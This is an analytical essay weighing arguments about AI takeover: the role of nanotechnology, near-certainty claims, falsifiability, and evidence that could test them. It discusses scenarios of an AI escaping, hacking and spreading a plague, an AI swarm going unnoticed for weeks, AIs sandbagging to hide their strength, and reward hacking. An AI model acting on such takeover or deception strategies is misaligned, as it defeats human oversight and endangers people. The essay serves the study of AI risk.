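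This looks like a motte-and-bailey, because the claim is near-certainty on the cover but a double-digit probability when challenged. In Bensinger's defence, he was showing MacAskill what followed from doubts about the optimistic case, and MIRI states plainly in *The Problem* that it expects human extinction with present methods, though Alexander finds its people cagey about the exact odds. It is fair to tell a doubter that a smaller risk would also justify action. Still, I agree with Shlegeris that people who choose "everyone dies" as a title should expect critics to hold them to it, and showing that a smaller risk also matters doesn't answer those critics.

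### Which conclusions need the mechanism?

A person can give up a mechanism but keep conclusions that only that mechanism supported. The table compares seven conclusions people draw about takeover. A "yes" in the nanotechnology column assumes that an AI could build the machines, which remains in doubt.

| Conclusion | Specific claim (nanotechnology) | List claim | Mechanism-free claim |
|---|---|---|---|
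| Speed: it is over in days or weeks | Yes, if development is also fast | Only by the fastest routes; robots and trusted systems take years | No; knowing who will win doesn't tell you when |
| No warning | Mostly; a few orders and one helper are easy to miss | In part; escapes, payments and recruits leave traces | Weakly; a clever AI would try to hide but might fail |
| Everyone dying at once | Yes | Barely; a disease would probably leave survivors | No |
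| Independence from human industry | Yes | Only after a long period of building | No |
| Extinction, not only loss of control | Yes, if the AI has no use for people | Eventually, if the AI keeps control and has no use for people | No; this depends on what the AI wants |
| Near-certainty | Only if the AI could almost certainly build the machines | Only if the routes don't share a doubtful condition | Only if the AI's advantage is known to be enormous |
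| Only one chance to get alignment right | Yes | In part; a failed attempt could teach people something | In part; nobody can undo a loss, but earlier AIs may give some practice |

Nanotechnology once directly supported the conclusion about speed. In the 2021 conversations, Yudkowsky expected world economic output to stay on trend until the end, because an AI building a nanosystem could leave that trend with nothing to pull it back. The book depends on speed much less, and the plague in its story lasts for years. According to *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Yudkowsky and Soares gave Sable little ability to improve itself until humanity had lost control, to show that the argument works without a rapid leap.

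Sable still succeeds without anyone realising in time, but this takes some luck. Kraus notes that the company runs no real safety tests on a system that can solve the most important open problem in mathematics, that intelligence agencies blame human hackers for Sable's cyberattacks, and that nobody suspects an AI of causing the plague. With nanotechnology, there would have been little for anyone to notice. The swarm at OpenAI gives the story some support, since people missed the signs for weeks, though they did eventually find out. *Contra Collier on IABIED* says that nobody expects a complete absence of warning signs, and that developers are already seeing a steady trickle of signs that aren't blatant enough to change their course.

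The idea that everyone would die at once depends almost entirely on nanotechnology. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss it in the supplement, together with the replicators that would cause it, and leave it out of the story of Sable. In Alexander's summary of that story's ending in Astral Codex Ten, the AI gets either automated factories or nanotechnology, whichever comes first, and then kills people directly or lets them die as a side effect, for example because its waste heat boils the oceans. Extinction in this version comes after the takeover and depends on the AI not caring about us, so it doesn't require nanobots.

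Nanotechnology's role in making an AI independent of human industry is harder to replace. When the commenter in the forum discussion said that takeover doesn't require nanotechnology, the reply was that sceptics want evidence specifically that an AI could replace the chip industry without giant supply chains or long, expensive experiments. Another forum commenter thinks that much of the risk depends on a superintelligence making supply lines almost free. If it can't, takeover is harder and uses more of the AI's resources, which improves the chances of controlling AIs or making deals with them. The list claim can replace nanotechnology here only with robots, which take time to build.

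Yudkowsky and Soares therefore draw fewer conclusions from nanotechnology than their critics sometimes suppose. They are still nearly certain, however, and none of the three kinds of claim supports that by itself. Collier presses this point hardest, saying she would have agreed with a book called *If Anyone Builds It, There's an Unacceptably High Chance We Might All Die*. She also objects to the Sable story's contrast between the AI's "deep" abilities and the "shallow" tricks that hold it back, because calling the safeguards shallow implies that they will eventually fail without showing that they will. A commenter replied that the book gives many examples of safeguards that have already failed. Collier answered that others have worked, and that the failures are a reason for great care, not proof that every safeguard will fail.

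### Only one chance

The argument that we get only one chance seems the most likely to hold up without a stated mechanism. *Contra Collier on IABIED* compares superintelligence to an asteroid that astronomers detect too late for a second attempt at deflecting it. We may have plenty of relevant experience with spacecraft, but if the attempt fails, everyone dies and nobody learns from the mistake. This is true whether or not the asteroid resembles anything we have dealt with before.

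Collier thinks that gradual progress would give people more than one shot, because they could learn from AIs nearly as capable as the dangerous ones. She accepts that her review overstated the role of a runaway intelligence explosion, but still thinks the argument requires some sudden jump. She doesn't think Yudkowsky and Soares can claim both that Sable is only a stronger version of today's models and that studying today's models would not help contain it. This is the closest she comes to a motte-and-bailey charge. Alexander similarly complains that the new technique Yudkowsky and Soares introduce to make Sable so capable "exactly justifies" their differences with more moderate writers.

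Commenters defended the story by saying that Sable's jump comes from three engineering advances, which is about what separates one real generation of models from the next. *Contra Collier on IABIED* says that Yudkowsky considers present research insufficient, not irrelevant. MacAskill's answer to that argument is that if the question is whether the research will be enough, he can't see how anyone could be so confident that it won't be, particularly when AI may help do it.

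I think both sides are right about different things. A successful takeover would be irreversible however it happened, so there is one chance in that sense. But having one chance doesn't mean failing. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky and Soares, in the online supplement, compare relying on earlier alignment techniques to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars after tests only on Earth. NASA's first attempt to land on Mars, Viking 1 in 1976, succeeded, though earlier spacecraft had studied the planet from orbit. Whether alignment researchers will have anything like those earlier missions depends on how gradually AI improves and whether it takes over suddenly. Nanotechnology used to be the main reason for expecting a sudden takeover.

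This affects policy. Yudkowsky and Soares would make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 (more than $200,000 worth of hardware) without international monitoring. Collier says this proposal depends on specific beliefs, including that the danger will come from one AI that other systems can't monitor or counter. MacAskill says he knows nobody who puts the risk at 10 percent and also thinks a global halt is the only way to reduce it. People can favour a halt for other reasons, but claiming that nothing else would help requires something close to the full bold position.

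### Too much detail and too little

People who expect a takeover complain in turn that critics call their argument science fiction if they describe a mechanism and vague if they don't. Alexander found the Sable scenario "unnecessarily dramatic sci-fi", whereas Barnett and colleagues fault the book for "vague theoretical arguments". An author can't satisfy both by adding or removing detail.

The complaint would be more serious if the same critics said both things, but mostly they don't. Alexander doesn't object to detail. He helped write *AI 2027*, which has far more of it than the Sable story, and he wants stories in which everything seems normal given the technology, "*The Martian* rather than *Star Wars*". He thinks Sable's hacking, secret copies and human admirers each give readers another chance to decide that the story sounds crazy, when companies would hand an AI control of the economy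 anyway because it made economic sense. His own scenario competes with the one he is criticizing, but the advice seems sound.

The chemistry critics don't always demand a mechanism either. A vague claim can be more honest than a precise one if the speaker doesn't know the details. In the forum thread *What if he just said "Some sort of super-powerful nanofactory-like thing?"*, the critic preferred that openly vague phrase to technical terms that were "at best misleading and at worst active misinformation". The critic still doubted that a million superintelligences could invent nanotechnology in a year with the resources available on Earth.

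Some critics apply a double standard. Alexander describes people who say that nobody may predict a catastrophe without a precise mathematical model of when and why it will happen, but who have no such model for their own worries that AI will entrench biases or erode social trust. If they accept those worries without a model, they can't reject predictions of catastrophe for lacking one.

It also matters which details are missing. For takeover, the useful details are the points where people could intervene, such as how long the AI would have to hide and who would supply the electricity, which is what a sceptic most wants to know. The older scenarios gave a lot of information about materials, but little is lost by leaving out the choice between diamond and iron.

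In *ASI existential risk*, the scientist and writer Michael Nielsen starts with a rough scenario in which a doomsday cult asks a superintelligence for help, then improves it one objection at a time. This lets readers see what each repair assumes, which is difficult when a writer changes the mechanism without comment. He says he doesn't intend the scenario to convince anybody, only to show how the arguments go. He ends with what he considers the best sceptical response, that governments and other institutions, with help from AI, will deal with new dangers as they have dealt with old ones.

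### The reverse charge

Critics can make the same kind of switch. They might prove that nobody knows how to build diamondoid machines (the motte) and then conclude that AI takeover is nonsense (the bailey), which doesn't follow.

titotal gives the clearest example, which is Torres citing the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" as a reason to dismiss AI risk. A commenter elsewhere reported seeing several posts on social media by people who had rejected the whole case because Yudkowsky seemed to make leaps of faith about nanotechnology. That is only an anecdote, but it fits the general pattern that Nielsen describes. He thinks many people find a rogue superintelligence implausible and mistakenly conclude that there is no existential risk at all, although people could also use a superintelligence to cause a catastrophe. His point is about danger in general, since a catastrophe that humans cause with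 AI is not a takeover.

The critics who have studied the question most closely avoid this mistake. They all reject either the nanotechnology scenario or the near-certainty of takeover, but they don't reject the danger. titotal and bhauth confine their conclusions to particular machines. Kraus says it is far too early for sceptics to declare victory. Collier thinks AIs could take over the world, and MacAskill puts the risk somewhere between 1 and 10 percent, depending on the definition.

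The review in Reason does worse. Its headline tells readers that superintelligent AI is not coming to kill them, but the reviewer concludes only that the question isn't the "easy call" Yudkowsky and Soares say it is. The reviewer's main reason for optimism is that markets, societies and ecosystems are too complex for any mind to predict and steer at will. But armies have won wars in bad weather, even though weather is too complex to predict far ahead. The complexity argument gives us reason to doubt that an AI could control everything, but it doesn't establish that the AI would lose.

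Confusing a whole field with its boldest member can lose the field funding. MacAskill recalls trying to persuade a potential donor who took AI takeover very seriously, and who could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety, to start funding it. He failed because the donor thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI development, which they considered a dumb idea that would never happen. MacAskill guessed that an article by Yudkowsky in Time magazine was a large part of the reason.

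## Can a takeover claim that names no mechanism be tested?

A chemist who doubts that an AI could build nanobots can cite laboratory evidence, but has nothing to check if the claim is only that a superintelligence would win somehow. Critics often call such claims unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible observation would contradict them. The philosopher Karl Popper used falsifiability to separate science from other kinds of belief.

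"Unfalsifiable stories of doom", an essay by Barnett and colleagues about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, compares the book's reasoning to theology because it consists of abstract arguments about ultrapowerful beings that don't exist and ends with a final judgement on humanity. They wouldn't call belief in a flat Earth theological, because that belief, though wrong, began with something people saw.

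The three run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate as much work as possible and would lose a great deal from the worldwide halt that Yudkowsky and Soares propose. They seem to have held similar views before they started the company, though, and Barnett had already made the same complaint about MIRI. Their commercial interest is a reason to check their arguments carefully, but it isn't evidence that they are wrong.

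### Alien goals and the power to win

Most of the essay is about what AIs would want. Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of misbehaviour as evidence that AIs have "alien drives", including a model that resorted to blackmail and one that called itself MechaHitler. Barnett and colleagues reply that these are human vices, since Hitler was a person. They also argue that training shapes an AI's behaviour far more directly than evolution shaped ours. They compare distrusting friendly AIs to distrusting a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies could be poisoned, they say, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

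A sceptic could win all of these arguments without weakening the claim that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would beat us. A commenter on a forum copy of the essay pointed out that the goals needn't be alien, because one superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be dangerous too. Barnett and colleagues come close to agreeing when they say that if people spent many generations engineering their children to be cleverer, the enhanced humans could eventually defeat everyone else easily.

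Barnett and colleagues discuss the power to take over in only one passage. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people get only one chance because there is a "before", when an AI is too weak to kill us or resist correction, and an "after", when it would succeed if it tried. Barnett and colleagues ask why anyone should expect such a sharp line. Their example of something in between is Microsoft, which nobody could simply switch off but which couldn't conquer the world either. They expect AIs to pass through a similar in-between stage, where people can notice problems and fix them, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

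This objection applies to a sudden takeover and doesn't imply that an AI at the far end of the range would lose. It can also be tested, and the evidence so far is mixed. The swarm at OpenAI in July 2026 was powerful enough to cause serious trouble but not to survive a shutdown, as the objection predicts for AIs in the middle of the range. But the company missed the warning signs for weeks, and Barnett and colleagues' argument depends on people noticing problems in time.

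S.K., a LessWrong user who reposted the whole essay with comments, responds to the passage by citing *AI 2027*. The leading company in that story also improves its models step by step, but one generation goes wrong unnoticed because the researchers can no longer read its reasoning. The story isn't evidence that this will happen, but it identifies a condition that repeated correction depends on. Developers must be able to read how their models reason, and outsiders could track whether they still can.

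### Could anything refute it?

People who call a takeover claim unfalsifiable may mean that nothing could ever refute it, that the people who hold it predict nothing before the catastrophe, or that people with rival views predict more. A defender could have a good answer to only one of these complaints.

The claim that any superintelligence would win is falsifiable in Popper's sense. It would be refuted if somebody built a superintelligence with the wrong goals and it tried to take over and lost. But nobody wants to run that test, and people might not survive if the AI won.

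Defenders could also protect the claim by saying that an AI that lost can't have been a superintelligence. To prevent this, they have to define superintelligence by something other than winning and check before the conflict whether the AI meets that definition.

"An AI will take over some day" is harder to refute, because no number of years without a takeover contradicts it. A commenter in an online discussion of Barnett's complaint compared the claim to the belief that Jesus will come again. If he came tomorrow, the people who deny it would be refuted, but if he didn't, neither side would have to change its view. Kokotajlo replied that each uneventful day still counts slightly against the belief.

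A numerical example illustrates his point. Suppose you give a 50 percent chance to the view that a superintelligence, once built, will take over, with a 10 percent chance of doing so each year. If the view is true, the probability of five years without a takeover is 0.9^5, or 0.59. If it is false, that probability is 1. After five years without a takeover, your confidence in the view should fall to 0.59 / 1.59, or about 37 percent, and after twenty to about 11 percent. Confidence can therefore decline gradually without any single observation refuting the claim. The years before anyone builds a superintelligence don't count, because the claim is about what happens afterwards.

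### What should happen before the end?

Barnett had earlier complained about this gap. Commenting on MIRI's plans for public communication, he wrote that several people there seemed to put the chance of human extinction from AI this century above 80 percent unless the world paused development, while he put it below 20. He was frustrated that they rarely made novel predictions about the time before the disaster. He thought that anyone whose model of the world supports such sweeping and confident claims should be able to use it to predict something that others can check sooner.

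Yudkowsky answers that endpoints are easier to predict than the steps towards them. Barnett thought this reversed the usual pattern in forecasting without a good reason. A defender replied that scientists can project the climate to 2100 although they can't forecast the weather two months ahead. Another person replied that climate scientists also make projections for 2040 and 2070, and that an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will appear in the sky on the way.

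Radioactive decay is a better example for the defenders. Nobody can say when an atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is 1 in 2^60, or about one in a billion billion. Barnett accepted that such cases exist but denied that anyone has comparable grounds for expecting one particular outcome from advanced AI. Physicists can be so sure about the atom because they have watched enormous numbers of others decay, and nobody has a similar record for takeovers.

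One critic asked how MIRI's people could have grown more confident over the years if their view made no predictions. Before you see a piece of evidence, the confidence you expect to have afterwards must equal your present confidence. If you are 80 percent sure, and there is an even chance that tomorrow's news will raise that to 90, the other possible news must lower it to 70. So anyone whose confidence has risen must have seen evidence that could have turned out differently and lowered it.

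One person who had grown more pessimistic explained why. He kept seeing flaws in other people's hopes for solving the problem, and his own attempts had failed too. He predicted that there would still be no clear theory of how to give an AI the right goals. That prediction could be proved wrong, but his answer doesn't address who would win a conflict.

Duncan Sabien, who endorses the book, says that MIRI's core predictions about how today's machines would go wrong are coming true, including deception, hacking and unintended drives. A critic replied on the EA Forum that researchers had noticed some of this long before MIRI existed. In a 1998 experiment, programmers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a target but forgot to penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles and kept collecting the reward. In 2004, a Lego robot learned to shuffle back and forth along a straight piece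 of track instead of completing the circuit. The prediction that machines would exploit badly chosen rewards was therefore correct but not new, and it too concerns goals.

A commenter drew seven predictions about AI's power from MIRI's first blog post, published in 2007, including that an AI could act over the internet without a body, earn money and be charismatic. The predictions have aged very well. But each was about what some AI could do one day, so a dull chatbot in 2025 wouldn't have refuted any of them.

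Barnett and colleagues think AI's current behaviour counts against the theory, because millions of people use AI every day and hardly ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. S.K. answers that no existing model could survive without people, so destroying humanity would gain it nothing. If a clever AI with bad goals would wait until it could win, both sides should expect good behaviour until then, so that behaviour can't settle much between them.

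An AI's power is easier to test than its goals because testers can tell it to win a contest and see whether it does, without knowing what it wants. An AI that wanted to hide its strength might lose on purpose, so a win would be more informative than a loss.

### Evidence that would count

If an AI's general advantage is supposed to make up for having fewer resources than humanity, these results should change people's minds about it.

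| What to watch | Should raise belief that an AI would win | Should lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Contests with few fixed rules, such as war games or business competitions, in which the AI starts with less | AIs beat skilled human teams, and each generation overcomes a larger handicap | Human teams with a modest head start keep winning as AIs improve |
| Physical experiments | AI planning cuts the number of trials a new device needs by ten times or more | The number of trials barely changes |
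| Robots | They run and repair a factory or power station for months without people | They keep needing human technicians |
| Persuasion | AIs talk people into serious risks or disloyalty | Effects stay small and fade |
| Escapes and break-ins | AIs survive for months while people hunt them | People remove even the most capable ones quickly |

For experimental work, the number of trials matters more than the speed of thought. A project that needs 100 trials, each with three days of thinking and four days in the laboratory, would take 700 days. An AI that did the thinking instantly would still need 400 days, but it would need only 40 if it also planned well enough to finish in ten trials. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to reduce the number of trials, and researchers could measure this now by giving similar laboratory projects to teams with and without AI planners.

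Real attempts to escape or seize control are the most direct evidence, but they are easy to misread. A failed attempt by one of today's models is weak evidence about a superintelligence, so the trend across generations matters more than any single case. The record also includes only the attempts that somebody noticed, so an AI that had escaped and stayed hidden wouldn't appear in it.

A commenter on the EA Forum argued that early humans were cleverer than other animals for a long time without dominating them, until a jump in intelligence let *Homo sapiens* wreak havoc across the globe. If AI power has a similar tipping point, AIs could lose every contest below it and still take over once they passed it. That is possible, but it would let a believer explain away any result. Believers who expect a tipping point should say roughly where it lies before the contests begin, or accept that losses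 count against their claim.

Betting is one way to hold people to their predictions, but it has proved difficult here. Someone complained that an attempt to agree on a bet with Soares had failed, and that when Christiano tried with Yudkowsky, they bet only on how soon an AI would solve International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Bensinger disputed that this account was honest.

People who expect a catastrophe would have no use for winnings afterwards, so a sceptic has to pay them first. Two EA Forum users negotiated a bet in which the sceptic would pay $1,000 up front and, if life was still more or less normal at the end of 2034, receive $2,000 multiplied by the growth of the world's stock markets in the meantime. If the other person invested the $1,000 in those markets, they would have half of what they owed, so the bet makes financial sense for them only if they think there is more than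 a 50 percent chance that they won't have to pay or that money won't matter by then. But that person described the outcome as either everyone being dead or infinite abundance, so the bet would test how soon AI transforms the world, and a paradise would settle it the same way as a takeover.

### What each kind of claim risks

Specific claims carry the greatest risk of public failure. Yudkowsky predicted in 1999 that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and when 2010 came anyone could see that it hadn't. But if someone says an AI would win with nanobots, chemists can also investigate that mechanism years before any AI tries it. Their results can support the claim as well as undermine it, and the recent placing of carbon on silicon supported it.

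A list claim has more for critics to examine, but each successful criticism weakens it less. If every item were definite, critics could in principle refute them all. They can't do this with AISafety.info's list because its last item is things nobody has thought of. Adding that item turns a list claim into a mechanism-free claim with examples.

No single laboratory result can settle a takeover claim that names no mechanism, but evidence from almost any field is slightly relevant. How much that evidence can count against the claim depends mainly on how confident the speaker is. Somebody who is 99 percent sure that a superintelligence would overcome humanity's head start should expect AIs not far below that level to overcome smaller head starts, and should doubt their view if those AIs can't, while somebody who puts the chance at 10 percent can accept almost any result. Barnett's demand for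 predictions is therefore much stronger against MIRI's near-certainty than against the modest view that takeover is possible.

When Kokotajlo asked whether Barnett's complaint applied to him, Barnett said no, because Kokotajlo had made many detailed predictions about the next several years. Yet Kokotajlo thinks a takeover is a serious danger, and describes his views as like MIRI's but less extreme. So Barnett is objecting to how certain people argue, and his objection doesn't rule out a takeover.

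### Do the rivals predict more?

Kokotajlo thinks it is a mistake to call any theory unfalsifiable by itself. He says two theories are unfalsifiable relative to each other when they make the same predictions, so if takeover can't be tested against a rival view, the rival can't be tested against takeover either. He recalls that most people used to say human-level AI wasn't coming. Now that they accept it is, he says, they call the remaining disagreement unfalsifiable, as if the earlier one had never happened.

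The commenter who brought up the Second Coming disagreed, saying that falsifiability isn't symmetric. One theory might require the sky to be green, another might rule that out, and a third might allow any colour. Only the first two make risky predictions.

Both are partly right. Suppose Ann is 95 percent sure that an AI team will win a particular contest, while Ben thinks the odds are even. If the AI loses, the evidence favours Ben's view by 0.50 to 0.05, or 10 to 1. If it wins, the evidence favours Ann's by 0.95 to 0.50, or 1.9 to 1. The comparison always involves two views, as Kokotajlo says, but a single result can count far more heavily against Ann's view than against Ben's. Over five straight wins, the evidence for Ann's view would multiply to about 25 to 1, so repeated results can still count heavily against a vague view like Ben's.

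The best-known rival view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to be profound but slow. A new ability in the lab has to become a product, people have to learn to use it, and then firms and laws have to change around it. Each step gives people a chance to intervene. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think self-improving AI would escape these limits, because improving an AI's design doesn't remove obstacles outside it. They also think people can control AI without first giving it the right goals, and that doing so doesn't look particularly hard.

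In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan says that the transformation will take decades and that preparations for catastrophic risks are on track, though there is work to do. When the *AI 2027* team asked what the world would look like in 2027, he and Kapoor said pretty much like 2025. They won't describe 2035 or 2045, because they think such scenarios make sense only to people who already hold the other view.

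*AI as Normal Technology* makes two predictions that could clearly be proved wrong. It predicts that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained humans, particularly teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections. It makes the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. The critique *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls these predictions "now-falsified or soon-to-be falsified".

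The persuasion experiments of 2026 are some evidence against the second prediction. The AI got people to give more money to charity than professional canvassers did. But the difference was only pence, and giving to charity isn't quite what most people mean by acting against their interests. Narayanan and Kapoor would have to say how large a sacrifice counts. The swarm at OpenAI is also some evidence against their view that control isn't especially hard, although the company was running those models with weakened safeguards.

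Their general thesis is much harder to test. They call it a very weak claim, and "almost tautological" to people who share their picture of how technology spreads. They say that disappointment with GPT-5 shouldn't have made anyone more sympathetic to it, and that a breakthrough tomorrow shouldn't make anyone less so, because it doesn't rest on the speed of AI progress. They concede that the thesis could be wrong, and that this is more likely if self-improving AI arrives. Their account therefore resembles the takeover argument in combining a broad claim that most news wouldn't disprove with a few narrower claims that news might disprove.

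In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a forecast of the years up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor say that his predictions about the technology proved "eerily accurate", but that his predictions about its effects on society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, and that he conceded this. That supports their view that abilities are easier to forecast than consequences. Takeover is a consequence, but it would also depend on abilities, so his record gives both camps some support and doesn't favour either overall.

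People from both camps have tried to agree on indicators that would tell the two views apart. Progress has been slow, partly because they disagree even about how quickly people are adopting AI now. Enthusiasts note that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that nearly a year after "thinking" models appeared in ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of its users used them on any given day. They are now building an early-warning system from a project that ranks AI agents. It is meant to show when agents cross thresholds that would make large effects on the world possible.
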